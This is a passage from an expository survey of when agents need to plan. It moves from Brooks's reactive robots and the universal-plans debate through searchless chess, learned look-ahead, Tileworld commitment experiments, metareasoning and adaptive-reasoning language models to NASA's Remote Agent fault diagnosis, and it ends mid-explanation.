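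A later stage can override an earlier one by tapping into one of its wires. An inhibiting tap blocks messages on the wire for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds. A suppressing tap also replaces them with its own messages, which the receiving machine cannot distinguish from the originals. Either kind must keep sending messages to maintain its effect. The prowling stage, for example, normally inhibits the signals that lift the legs, so the robot sits still. When the infrared sensors detect movement, the inhibition stops briefly and the robot walks.

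The layers improved the robot's walking. With a single 5 cm obstacle in its path, force balancing reduced the variation in its pitch by about 35%, and adding pitch stabilisation brought the total reduction to 47%. With all eight stages running, the robot could follow a slowly walking person.

But nothing in the robot represents following a person. Brooks points out that none of the communication with the leg circuits refers to the task. The robot does have goals at a lower level. Each leg has a register holding the position it should be in, which is a set-point like a thermostat's, and one central machine drives the sum of the six legs' forward and backward angles toward zero. So the robot is goal-governed when it moves a leg but only goal-serving when it follows somebody. Following was Brooks's goal, and he designed the robot so that its small reactions together achieve it.

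The robot is reflexive and has a short memory. If a leg meets resistance, a register makes that leg lift higher on the next step and is then reset. No register stores where the person was last seen. If the person stepped behind a screen, the robot would walk on briefly and then stop, because it has no information for working out where they might reappear. Kirsh (1991) made a similar argument in reply to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. He accepted that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do.

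### Goals that a compiler turns into wiring

Brooks designed his network by hand and never had to write down what the robot was for. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a method in which the designer writes down the robot's purpose, but the robot still only reacts. They started by defining what a machine knows by how its state correlates with the state of its environment, in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986). If one bit in the machine is on only when a door is open, then whenever that bit is on, the machine knows that the door is open, although it stores no sentence about doors.

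Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, described Gapps, a language in which the programmer states a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. Before the robot runs, a compiler applies these rules to produce a circuit of conditions paired with actions. While the robot is running, the circuit outputs the action for the first condition that is true. This takes about the same short time however complicated the original goals were.

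One of her examples is a robot that can push blocks and talk. It has three goals, in order of priority: avoid crashing, get a certain block into room 3, and avoid bothering people. Usually it can satisfy all three by pushing the block. But if the block is in a corner, the robot would have to hit a wall to get behind it, so it gives up its lowest-priority goal and asks a person to move the block. The compiler did all the reasoning about priorities beforehand, possibly days earlier, though an onlooker might think the robot had just weighed politeness against its errand.

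In this design, the goals are part of the compiler's input, so changing them normally means compiling a new circuit, much as making a thermostat more fuel-efficient means rebuilding it. Kaelbling suggests avoiding this by giving the robot a standing goal of following orders. The robot then perceives each command as it would perceive an obstacle. It now has a target that someone can change by telling it to go to a different room, so it is goal-governed in that respect, although it still doesn't compare possible futures.

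She also shows how to add planning. Suppose the robot has to be in a certain room by a certain time. If it has a plan for getting there, it takes the first step. If it has no plan and time is short, it drives toward the room. Otherwise it sits still until its perception component has produced a plan. The circuit that chooses actions is as simple as before, but the perception component that feeds it now includes a planner. Someone who looked only at the circuit could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't plan.

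### An action for every situation

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed doing all the planning before the robot acts. A classical planner takes a starting situation and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner took only the goal, and specified a reaction for each anticipated situation. In his example, a baby knocks over the robot's blocks, and the robot looks at the new arrangement and does what the plan prescribes for it.

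In its simplest form, a universal plan is a lookup table with one action for each situation. Suppose the goal is to build a particular tower out of three labelled blocks. If it doesn't matter where the towers stand, the plan needs 13 entries, one for each possible arrangement of the blocks: six with all three in one tower, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and one with all three standing separately.

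Five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. Each entry in the lookup table for ten blocks fits in one byte, because there are at most 100 moves (each block can go onto the table or onto one of the nine others). The whole lookup table would take about 59 megabytes, which was a lot in 1987 but is less than many phone apps use now. Twenty blocks have about $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ arrangements, and their lookup table would need more than 300 billion gigabytes.

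These figures are for a single goal. A robot that might have to build any arrangement of ten blocks would need a separate table for each one, or about 3.5 million gigabytes in total. A planner could use the same program for every arrangement.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Storing a plan as a table takes a lot of space. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that a circuit usually can't produce the same actions with far fewer parts, because there are far more possible plans than small circuits.

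Suppose a robot has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, and that every combination of readings is possible. There are then $2^n$ situations. If the robot has $a$ output wires, each on or off, the number of different universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

Now take circuits built from $g$ gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of such gate. Each of the $2g$ gate inputs and $a$ outputs can connect to any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors, so the number of circuits is at most

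$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

Two different plans can't share a circuit. If there are more plans than circuits of a given size, some plans need a bigger circuit.

Even a robot that only has to decide whether to act ($a = 1$) has $2^{1024}$ possible plans if it has 10 sensors. There are fewer than $2^{1020}$ circuits with 62 gates, so fewer than one plan in 16 has a circuit that small. Sixty-two gates is very little, but the same formulas give about 20 million gates for 30 sensors, 15 billion for 40 and 12 trillion for 50. Ginsberg concluded that the size of a universal plan generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and that a robot must be able to think before it acts.

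He thought reactive systems were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, and he accepted that a designer could plan for all the likely contingencies. He worried about the unlikely ones. If the baby keeps moving the first block while he is fetching the second, he might try carrying both at once, or he might lock the baby in the bathroom. The right response could even depend on whose baby it is. A table would have to include all these possibilities in advance.

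The counting argument is correct, but it is about *arbitrary* plans. Nearly all of the $2^{1024}$ plans in the example pair situations with actions at random and would be useless to a robot. Ginsberg recognised that the argument also seems to count against planners, since a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to work out what to do, and that the world is predictable enough for programs to do the same. But a reactive system might be able to exploit that predictability too.

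### Copying a tower with 152 gates

Chapman (1989) made a similar reply in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He pointed out that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, because there are exponentially many possible images. Vision works because real images have structure. Chapman had a stake in the debate because Ginsberg's article had criticised *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987), which described a program that produced activity that appeared planned without using explicit models of the world.

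Ginsberg had proposed a test: stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". In response, Chapman took one day to write Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. He demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ configurations. The circuit that selects its actions has 152 gates.

Blockhead manages this by ignoring nearly everything. It has a handful of visual markers, which work like fingers pointing at places in the scene, and it can't see anything that it isn't pointing at. It copies a tower like this:

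1. It moves one marker to the bottom block of the tower it is copying and reads the letter.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and points a second marker at it.
3. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of whatever is on that block, and puts the top block on the table. It repeats this until the block it wants is clear.
4. It puts that block on the new tower, which it keeps track of with a further marker.
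5. It moves the first marker up one block and starts again, stopping when the marker reaches empty space.

Blockhead would act the same way whatever order the blocks on top were in, while a full table would have a separate entry for each order.

The markers also serve as memory. If Blockhead looks at the same scene with its markers in different places, it may act differently. In this task, a little memory replaces the planning or enormous table that would otherwise be needed. Blockhead is both reactive and reflexive by the definition used here, because it keeps track of its progress but never compares possible futures. Chapman, however, said it was a misapprehension to call Pengi, which has the same architecture, reactive.

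Ginsberg had already objected to a similar solution by Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher. He complained that Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by inventing sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place, which made a solution hardly surprising. Chapman's markers are much more general than those sensors, and he argued that human vision has similar abilities. But his program's visual system reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing real images. And Blockhead can copy a tower without planning only because Chapman had already worked out the procedure.

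Chapman said many tasks needed planning, and he listed blindness to certain kinds of novel situations among the best criticisms of Pengi.

### Rules with blanks in them

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a store of ready-made reactions, which saves time but takes more space. He thought both extremes of this trade-off were undesirable, but that it was worth using more space than Ginsberg wanted. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought his critics accepted this distinction.

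*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) gave the better answer to the counting argument five years later. It showed that actual universal plans for $N$ blocks grow only in proportion to $N^3$, although the number of arrangements grows roughly as $N^N$. Going from ten blocks to twenty makes such a plan about eight times bigger, but it makes the full table more than five trillion times bigger.

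The saving comes from variables, which let one rule cover many blocks. Two rules are enough to build any arrangement from any other, with any number of blocks. Call a block "settled" if it is already where it belongs and so is everything under it. Then:

1. If a block with nothing on top can go straight to a place where it will be settled, move it there.
2. Otherwise, take an unsettled block from the top of some tower and put it on the table.

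The robot applies whichever rule fits the current arrangement of blocks and never looks ahead. If a baby interferes, the robot carries on from the new arrangement. It moves each block at most twice, unless somebody interferes.

These rules don't always find the shortest solution, because blocks can get in each other's way and the number of moves may depend on which one the robot puts down first. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved that finding a solution is easy but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so probably no method can find it quickly in every case. Whether a robot needs to plan here therefore depends on whether it has to build the tower in as few moves as possible.

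### What planning can be traded for

In principle, a table can replace run-time planning whenever the possible goals and situations are finite, as stored routes could replace the route planner in a small town. A system using the table acts exactly as it would with the planner, so in a task like this nobody can prove from behaviour alone that a system is planning as it acts. The table takes memory to store and work to fill. If the task has structure, a designer can find short rules that make the table unnecessary, but finding them takes work too.

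A planner can be seen as a compressed table of situations and the actions to take in them. It is a short program that can regenerate any entry when the robot needs it, but this takes time.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) proved that universal plans can't in general be small, fast and guaranteed to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. (The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, which most complexity theorists believe.) A plan with that guarantee always exists if either size or speed doesn't matter. An enormous decision tree can give the right action quickly, while a small program can run a complete planner at every step, carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan.

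Their proof uses a task that amounts to setting switches. Each switch can be set only once, to the left or the right. The aim is to satisfy every condition on a list, such as "switch 1 is left, or switch 4 is right, or switch 7 is left". With 10 switches there are at most 8,000 such conditions, and no solution takes more than 8,020 steps. Solutions are therefore short, but one wrong setting early on can make the goal unreachable, and no simple rule is known for avoiding this. Mistakes with blocks can be undone, because a robot can always put them back on the table. A small, fast universal plan for the switches would also solve one of the standard hard problems in computer science quickly.

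Jonsson and Bäckström also describe how a system that chooses afresh at every step can get stuck. Suppose a robot has to press a button, but its planner always produces plans that first toggle an irrelevant lamp and then press the button. These plans work, but a robot that carries out only the first step and then plans again will switch the lamp on and off forever. It can avoid this by always finding the shortest plan, or by remembering its plan and following it.

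Other approaches fall between planning everything in advance and starting from nothing at each step. Nilsson later developed programs that react through circuits but build those circuits while running. These circuits are more compact because they don't have to cover every possible contingency.

### Chess without search

Ginsberg also used chess as an example. A universal plan for chess would need a reply to every possible move, and shifting one piece by a single square can completely change the right reply. He saw no reason to believe that a reasonable number of gates could hold such a plan. Chess has more than $10^{44}$ legal positions, too many to store in a table, and for decades all the strongest chess programs searched through possible continuations before each move.

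In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on positions from 10 million games. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The program does not try out sequences of moves. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

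A network with vastly fewer parameters than there are chess positions plays well in positions it has never seen, so Ginsberg underestimated how much structure there was to exploit. This doesn't refute the counting argument, since the network plays imperfectly and chess is far from an arbitrary function.

Producing the network still involved planning. The network learned to imitate about 15 billion scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that does search. Stockfish spent around 50 milliseconds on each position and move, or roughly 24 years of computation in total on a single processor. The researchers had moved the search to before the game, as Schoppers did with his planner, and training then compressed the results. When they presented the work at a conference later that year, they renamed it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

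The network also had a weakness much like that of the robot with the lamp. When a position is overwhelmingly winning, many moves look almost equally good, and a system that chooses afresh each turn can keep switching between them without finishing the game. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all were almost certain to win. The network also received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition.

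### Looking ahead inside a network

A program is "searchless" if its programmers didn't write a search procedure into it. Its network could still have learned to compute future moves in some of its many layers, between receiving a position and producing a move.

Erik Jenner and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using a different network, the one that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without its usual search on puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network couldn't. The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace one square's activity with activity from a slightly altered position and measure how much worse the network's choice of move became. The square where the player's move after next would land was often unusually important, even though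 nothing had happened there yet. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to identify the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time in positions with one clear line of play.

This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them in choosing the present one. It doesn't quite show that the network plans by comparing predicted results, because it might compute one likely continuation and ignore the alternatives. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended the work and found signs that the same network represents more than one line of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent of this varied a lot between positions. Nobody has shown that it looks ahead in ordinary positions as it does in these puzzles, and the results may not apply to DeepMind's network.

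The evidence is stronger for Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck against a wall. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game only from rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. They found that its internal activity encoded the routes it was going to push the boxes along. When they changed this activity to encode a different route, the network often took it. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in a similar network and found that when a route ran into an obstacle, the network erased the route's last few steps so that an alternative could develop.

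In Sokoban, at least, training a system built only to react can produce one that plans. The system plans how to move boxes, without using sentences, so this is neither verbal nor self-directed deliberation.

Ginsberg suggested that behaviour is cognitive if the system can improve it by spending extra mental effort. The chess networks don't meet this criterion when they run without search, since they do the same amount of computation for every position. The Sokoban networks do meet it, because they carry information from one step to the next and solve more levels if they get a few extra steps of computation before their first move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that their network often made pointless moves at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. It made fewer of these moves when it was given extra time to compute first, so it had apparently learned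 to use them to gain time for computation.

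## Simulated agents that decide when to reconsider a plan

The Sokoban network could pace while it worked out a route because the boxes stayed where they were. In a world that changes by itself, a plan may be out of date before it is ready, and the world keeps changing while the agent carries it out. The agent must therefore decide how long to follow its plan before thinking again. A robot that looks up a precomputed reaction at every step doesn't face this choice, because it has no plan to abandon. Since 1990, researchers have studied the choice in simulations simple enough to run thousands of times.

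### Tileworld and its agents

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the best-known of these simulations, Tileworld, in 1990. An agent moves around a grid one square at a time, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, and scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and vanish at rates the experimenter sets. A hole may close when the agent is two squares away, or a better one may open behind it.

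Many of the agents that researchers have tested there follow the belief-desire-intention design, which builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people use plans. The agent's beliefs describe the world, including where the holes are. Its desires are the results it might pursue, and its intentions are the ones it has committed itself to. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give a version of the control loop that runs roughly like this:

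1. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions.
3. If it does reconsider, it lists its options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. It carries out the next action in its plan and goes back to the start.

Intentions let the agent ignore most of what happens instead of having to choose a hole from scratch at every square. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes an agent that screens out any option that conflicts with its existing goals, unless the option looks important enough to trigger an override. Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) defines how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. One agent might give up on a hole only when it closes, while another might switch to any hole worth more.

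The decision in step 2 is about the agent's own state. Dropping an intention changes a record inside the agent, and only later changes how the agent moves on the grid. If the agent weighs keeping its commitment against reopening it, it is deliberating about itself in a simple, wordless way. But a designer can also settle step 2 with a fixed rule, such as "never reconsider until the plan is finished". An agent with that rule has commitments but never deliberates about whether to keep them.

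### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared fixed rules of this kind in 1991, using a simplified Tileworld. Their bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering, and their cautious agents reconsidered at every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it collected. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning took little time, and bold agents did better otherwise.

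Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments on a grid 20 squares wide, where the agent only had to reach a hole to score. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. Schut and Wooldridge varied the "dynamism", roughly the number of ticks for each step the agent takes, from 1 to 80. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps.

Suppose a hole is seven squares away and planning takes four steps. The bold agent plans once and then walks, taking 11 steps, while the cautious agent plans again before every move, taking 35. At a dynamism of 28, the bold agent arrives after 308 ticks, when most holes would still be open. The cautious agent needs 980 ticks, and by then even the longest-lived hole has closed.

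When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one at a dynamism of about 28, where a hole lasts between about 9 and 34 steps. At lower dynamism, the bold agent did better. This is a bit surprising, since replanning did not delay the cautious agent. Perhaps an agent that keeps turning towards the nearest hole wastes some of the moves it has already made.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that broke off a plan only on certain events, such as the target hole vanishing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than purely bold ones. The first trigger helps because a purely bold agent whose target vanishes when it is five steps away still walks those five steps. Reconsidering whenever *any* hole appears is more wasteful. If the agent is near the middle of a 20-by-20 grid and three squares from its target, only 24 of the other 399 squares are nearer, so about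 94% of new holes wouldn't be close enough to justify reconsidering on distance alone.

These agents resemble Charlton and Starkey's model of the practised driver, whose conscious control takes over only when something fails to match. They also have the same weakness, in that an event will not interrupt the plan unless someone chose it as a trigger in advance.

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate. Its advantage was largest at intermediate rates and not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. In a slow world, an agent meets few distractions and has plenty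 of time to consider them. In a very fast one, ignoring an opportunity does more harm because the agent will complete so few tasks anyway, and both agents scored very badly.

Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no conditions in which the least committed agent performed best. The results don't necessarily conflict, because her agents and simulated world differed from theirs. But they suggest that the point at which caution starts to help depends heavily on the details of the simulation.

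### When another second of thought is worth it

A fixed rule is good only in the conditions it suits. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a more general one, which treats thinking as an action with a price. An agent should deliberate further only if the expected improvement in its choice is greater than the cost of the time. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain the rule in detail. In slightly simplified notation, the net value of a computation $d$ is

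$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i u_i\big] - \mathbb{E}[u_\alpha] - TC(|d|)$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's estimate of action $i$'s value after the computation, and $\alpha$ is the action it would take if it stopped thinking now. $TC(|d|)$ is the value lost because of the time the computation takes. The agent repeatedly does the computation with the highest net value, and acts once no computation has a positive net value.

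Suppose an agent is heading for hole A, which is worth 10 points after allowing for the walk. Hole B is worth 14 if the path to it is clear and 2 if it is blocked. The two are equally likely, so B is worth 8 on average, and without further thought the agent goes to A and gets 10. One second of thought would tell it whether the path is clear. Half the time it would switch to B and get 14, and half the time it would stay with A and get 10. That averages 12, so the thought improves the choice by 2 points.

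In a slow world, a second's delay might lose the agent half a point. The net value is then $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the agent should think. In a fast world, where the delay loses it 3 points, the net value is $2 - 3 = -1$, so it should start walking.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make thinking worthwhile. If B could only turn out to be worth 9 or 7, the agent would go to A either way, so it would gain nothing by finding out, and any delay would be a loss.

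*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968, before Russell and Wefald. The paper also proves that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs can't exceed the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the value lost with each computation. In the slow world above, that limit is $2 / 0.5 = 4$ seconds.

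This limit applies only to the average. An agent might have to choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one that is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. It can simulate the uncertain option, using little computation each time. As long as the simulated successes and failures stay nearly equal, another simulation is worth running, and they could stay nearly equal for any number of simulations. So even an ideal agent will occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, though very long runs are extremely unlikely.

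### Thinking about whether to think

Computing $V(d)$ also takes time. If the agent took five seconds to find out that one second of thought was worth 1.5 points, it would lose 2.5 points in the slow world before it started. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese treat this as a problem of dividing limited resources, since whatever an agent uses to reason about its reasoning is no longer available for the task.

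*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that the higher-level problem is also harder than the one it is supposed to help with. An agent choosing between two holes has only two options, but if it can first run up to ten different checks in any order, it has nearly ten million possible sequences of checks to choose from. If it also tried to calculate whether that choice was worth making carefully, it would face the same kind of regress as a person who has to deliberate about whether to deliberate.

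Approximations end the regress of reasoning about reasoning by using a crude rule at the top level. Russell and Wefald's agent considers only one computation at a time, and judges each as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This makes the rule practical, but Hay and colleagues point out that the agent tends to stop computing too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

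For example, suppose that hole A is still worth 10 points, but hole B is worth 20 if two obstacles are both out of the way and nothing otherwise. Each obstacle is independently out of the way half the time, and the agent loses half a point for each one it checks. If the first check finds its obstacle out of the way, B is worth 10 points on average, which is no better than A. Judged alone, the first check therefore can't improve the choice, so the agent skips it. An agent that considered both checks together would find B worth taking a quarter of the time, for an average of $0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 10 = 12.5$ points. It would need the second check only if the first obstacle was out of the way, so it would lose 0.75 points to checking on average and end up with 1.75 more than it would get from A.

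Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the one-step rule would think, an ideal agent would think too, so the rule can only err by making the agent think too little.

*Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that existing rules for when to reconsider a plan are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. It proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a prospect incompatible with its current plan scores well enough on a feature that the agent can assess with very little computation. In Tileworld, that feature might be the number of points on a hole. Such a feature can be misleading, as when a 50-point hole is behind a wall, but then the agent has wasted only one round of planning.

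### An agent that sets its own commitment

Schut and Wooldridge built Russell and Wefald's idea into step 2 of the belief-desire-intention loop. Since their agent had only one kind of thinking to consider, reconsidering its intention, the calculation was very short. It kept going as long as

$$\text{distance to its hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}$$

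and reconsidered otherwise. The estimate covers the holes that have appeared since it last reconsidered. The agent calculates it from the rate at which holes usually appear, without checking where they are.

If the average distance is 8 squares and about two holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 4 squares. An agent three squares from its target continues with its plan, and one six squares away stops to reconsider it.

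When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell to about the bold agent's level. Schut and Wooldridge still consider this a success because the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. But the score didn't penalize moves, and an agent that spends more time planning has less time to move.

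The formula also doesn't count the time spent planning as a loss, which is central to Russell and Wefald's rule. In the experiments, the adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as planning got slower. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. That is a valid reason, but slower planning also takes more time away from acting, which is a reason to plan less often, and the formula doesn't balance the two.

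The adaptive agent deliberates about its own commitment, but only by comparing two numbers. When planning took a long time, it scored barely higher than an agent that never reconsidered a commitment until it had finished its plan.

### What a grid leaves out

Pollack acknowledges that Tileworld trades realism for control. The trade is reasonable for showing that a factor matters, because an experimenter can change the speed of the world and keep everything else the same. The experiments are good evidence that how often an agent should reconsider depends on the rate of change and how long planning takes, and that no fixed rule is best everywhere. The crossing point of 28 does not generalize in the same way, because it depends on the size of the grid and how long holes last, and nobody can directly measure the dynamism of a hospital ward or a warehouse.

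Even the rate of change is hard to measure well. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* criticises some test domains because researchers can easily isolate and measure only a limited number of features of the environment. It adds that even Tileworld has this weakness to some degree.

Schut and Wooldridge's agent also had some unusual advantages. It could see the whole grid, its moves never failed, and the researchers had given it accurate, unchanging statistics about the appearance of new holes. A real agent would have to learn these statistics and might not notice when they changed. The simulated agent also couldn't do anything disastrous. If it missed a hole, it lost 10 points and another hole soon opened. Average effectiveness is therefore a sensible measure here, but it would be a poor one for a task in which a single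 late reconsideration could kill somebody.

Some newer simulations remove a few of these advantages. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must find its way from home to food every day. The food and barriers may move overnight, and the agent is unsure of its own position, so both its map and its estimate of where it is on the map may be wrong.

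### Learning when to think

Many language models can now similarly either answer at once or write a reasoning trace first, which takes time and money. Some driving models have the same two options. Researchers usually train the model to recognise when reasoning is worthwhile, rather than calculating its value each time.

The training method in *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) has the model attempt the same problem directly and with reasoning. If it gets three of four direct attempts right and all four attempts with reasoning, the difference is an estimate of the benefit of reasoning on that problem. Russell and Wefald's rule requires the same quantity, but *Switch-Reasoner* does the computation to estimate it during training.

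A model trained with the method in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a fairly easy set, and reasoned more often on harder competition problems. It did better on the problems it answered directly than on those it reasoned about, presumably because it mostly reasoned about the harder ones.

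This kind of training is unstable. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes "routing collapse", which starts when one of two ways of answering earns slightly more reward. The model then uses it more often, so training reinforces it more, until the model never uses the other. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports a related failure in a model that calls software tools. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, the model still reasoned every time. Models that always answer the same way have a fixed policy, much like the bold and cautious agents.

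*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that play Crafter, a survival game on a grid. This case is closer to Tileworld than answering a single question is, because a model answering a single question has no earlier plan to keep or drop. At each step of the game, the model either names an action or writes a new plan in words and then names an action. The plan remains part of its input on later steps, so this is verbal deliberation in Faudemay's sense. The model decides to plan by starting its output with a marker that opens a plan. It does not deliberate further before making that choice, so there is no regress.

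Without special training, a model with 70 billion parameters did better when it planned at intermediate intervals than when it planned at every step or never. Planning too often hurt its performance even though the game waits for the player, so planning used up none of the agent's time in the world. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most. The bold agent's lead over the cautious one in slow worlds where planning took no time may have had a similar cause. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since it tended to plan either always or never.

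The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then learned from rewards. It did clearly better than a copy that had imitated the same moves with the plans removed. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, a model that was allowed to plan did worse than one that wasn't. The trained model produced 85% less text than the untrained larger one and scored about the same, 0.387 against 0.379.

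The plans affected what the trained model did. When people wrote plans for it, it collected diamonds, which completes the game and was something it had never done by itself. Yet when the researchers raised the penalty for writing plans, the model wrote fewer of them and its score didn't fall much. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to plan inside the network instead of in words. It might instead have learned habits that no longer needed a plan, and its scores can't show which happened.

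## A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults

Unlike the simulated agents in Tileworld, a spacecraft can't rely on its actions to work, because its hardware may fail millions of miles from anyone who could repair it. In May 1999, NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to a program called Remote Agent. The program tracked the state of the hardware, looked for the most likely explanation when a reading was unexpected, and made a new plan when it couldn't repair a fault. But within a day it stopped carrying out its plan because of a bug in its own code, which its model of the spacecraft did not cover.

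### Goals instead of command sequences

Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. Remote Agent could accept goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), NASA's main report on the project, lists goals for the flight that included an hour of navigation work every day and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A store called the mission profile held the goals. Ground staff could edit it by radio, or bypass the goals and send ordinary commands.

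The planner and scheduler, one of Remote Agent's three main parts, turned goals into a plan. To navigate, for example, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software and scheduled a turn to point the camera at each. It couldn't schedule photographs for times when the engine was thrusting, and it had to keep total power demand within what the solar panels could supply. When a partial plan broke one of these rules, the planner went back and tried a different option. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities but took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The planner reserved time in each plan for computing the next one.

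The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity down into commands. It treated a goal as a state to maintain for some length of time, so it was goal-governed in the same way as a thermostat. If a device had to be on from noon until two and shut off at one, the executive would try to turn it on again.

The third part, Livingstone, inferred the condition of the hardware. It received a copy of every command the executive sent, and sensor readings that other software had reduced to rough categories such as "high" or "zero". It combined these with a model that listed the possible modes of each component. For example, a power switch had seven possible modes, including on, off, stuck on and stuck off. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how Livingstone used this one model both to diagnose faults and to find repairs.

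The designers considered working out all the responses in advance, as Schoppers did for his robot. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) argues that this is impractical when several things can fail during a long mission, because there are too many possible situations. Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 included 12 switches with seven modes each, which gives nearly 14 billion combinations before counting valves, thrusters or sensors. Repairs can also interfere with each other. The mechanisms that pointed the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine would briefly cut off control of the panels.

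### A camera that wouldn't turn off

On the first day, the experimenters simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position by feeding Remote Agent false readings. (The mission's managers didn't want it to turn the camera off anyway, because they were worried about the effect on temperatures.) Remote Agent dealt with the fault roughly like this:

1. The executive commanded the camera's switch to turn off. From the command and its previous estimate of the switch's mode, Livingstone predicted the readings it should receive.
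2. The readings indicated that the switch was still on, which contradicted the prediction.
3. Livingstone searched for the likeliest combination of component modes that fitted the readings, and reported a switch failure to the executive.
4. The executive asked for a repair. Livingstone searched the same model for the cheapest action that would help, such as sending the command again.
5. The executive tried this repeatedly without success, until Livingstone had no more repairs to suggest and classed the switch as permanently stuck.
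6. The executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state, and sent the planner a description of its current condition.
7. The planner produced a new plan in which the camera stayed on and used power throughout, and the executive started on it.

If the command had worked on the second attempt, the original plan would have continued, since it included some spare time for such delays.

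Step 3 is less obvious than it sounds, because sensors also fail. Livingstone ranked explanations using Bayes' rule:

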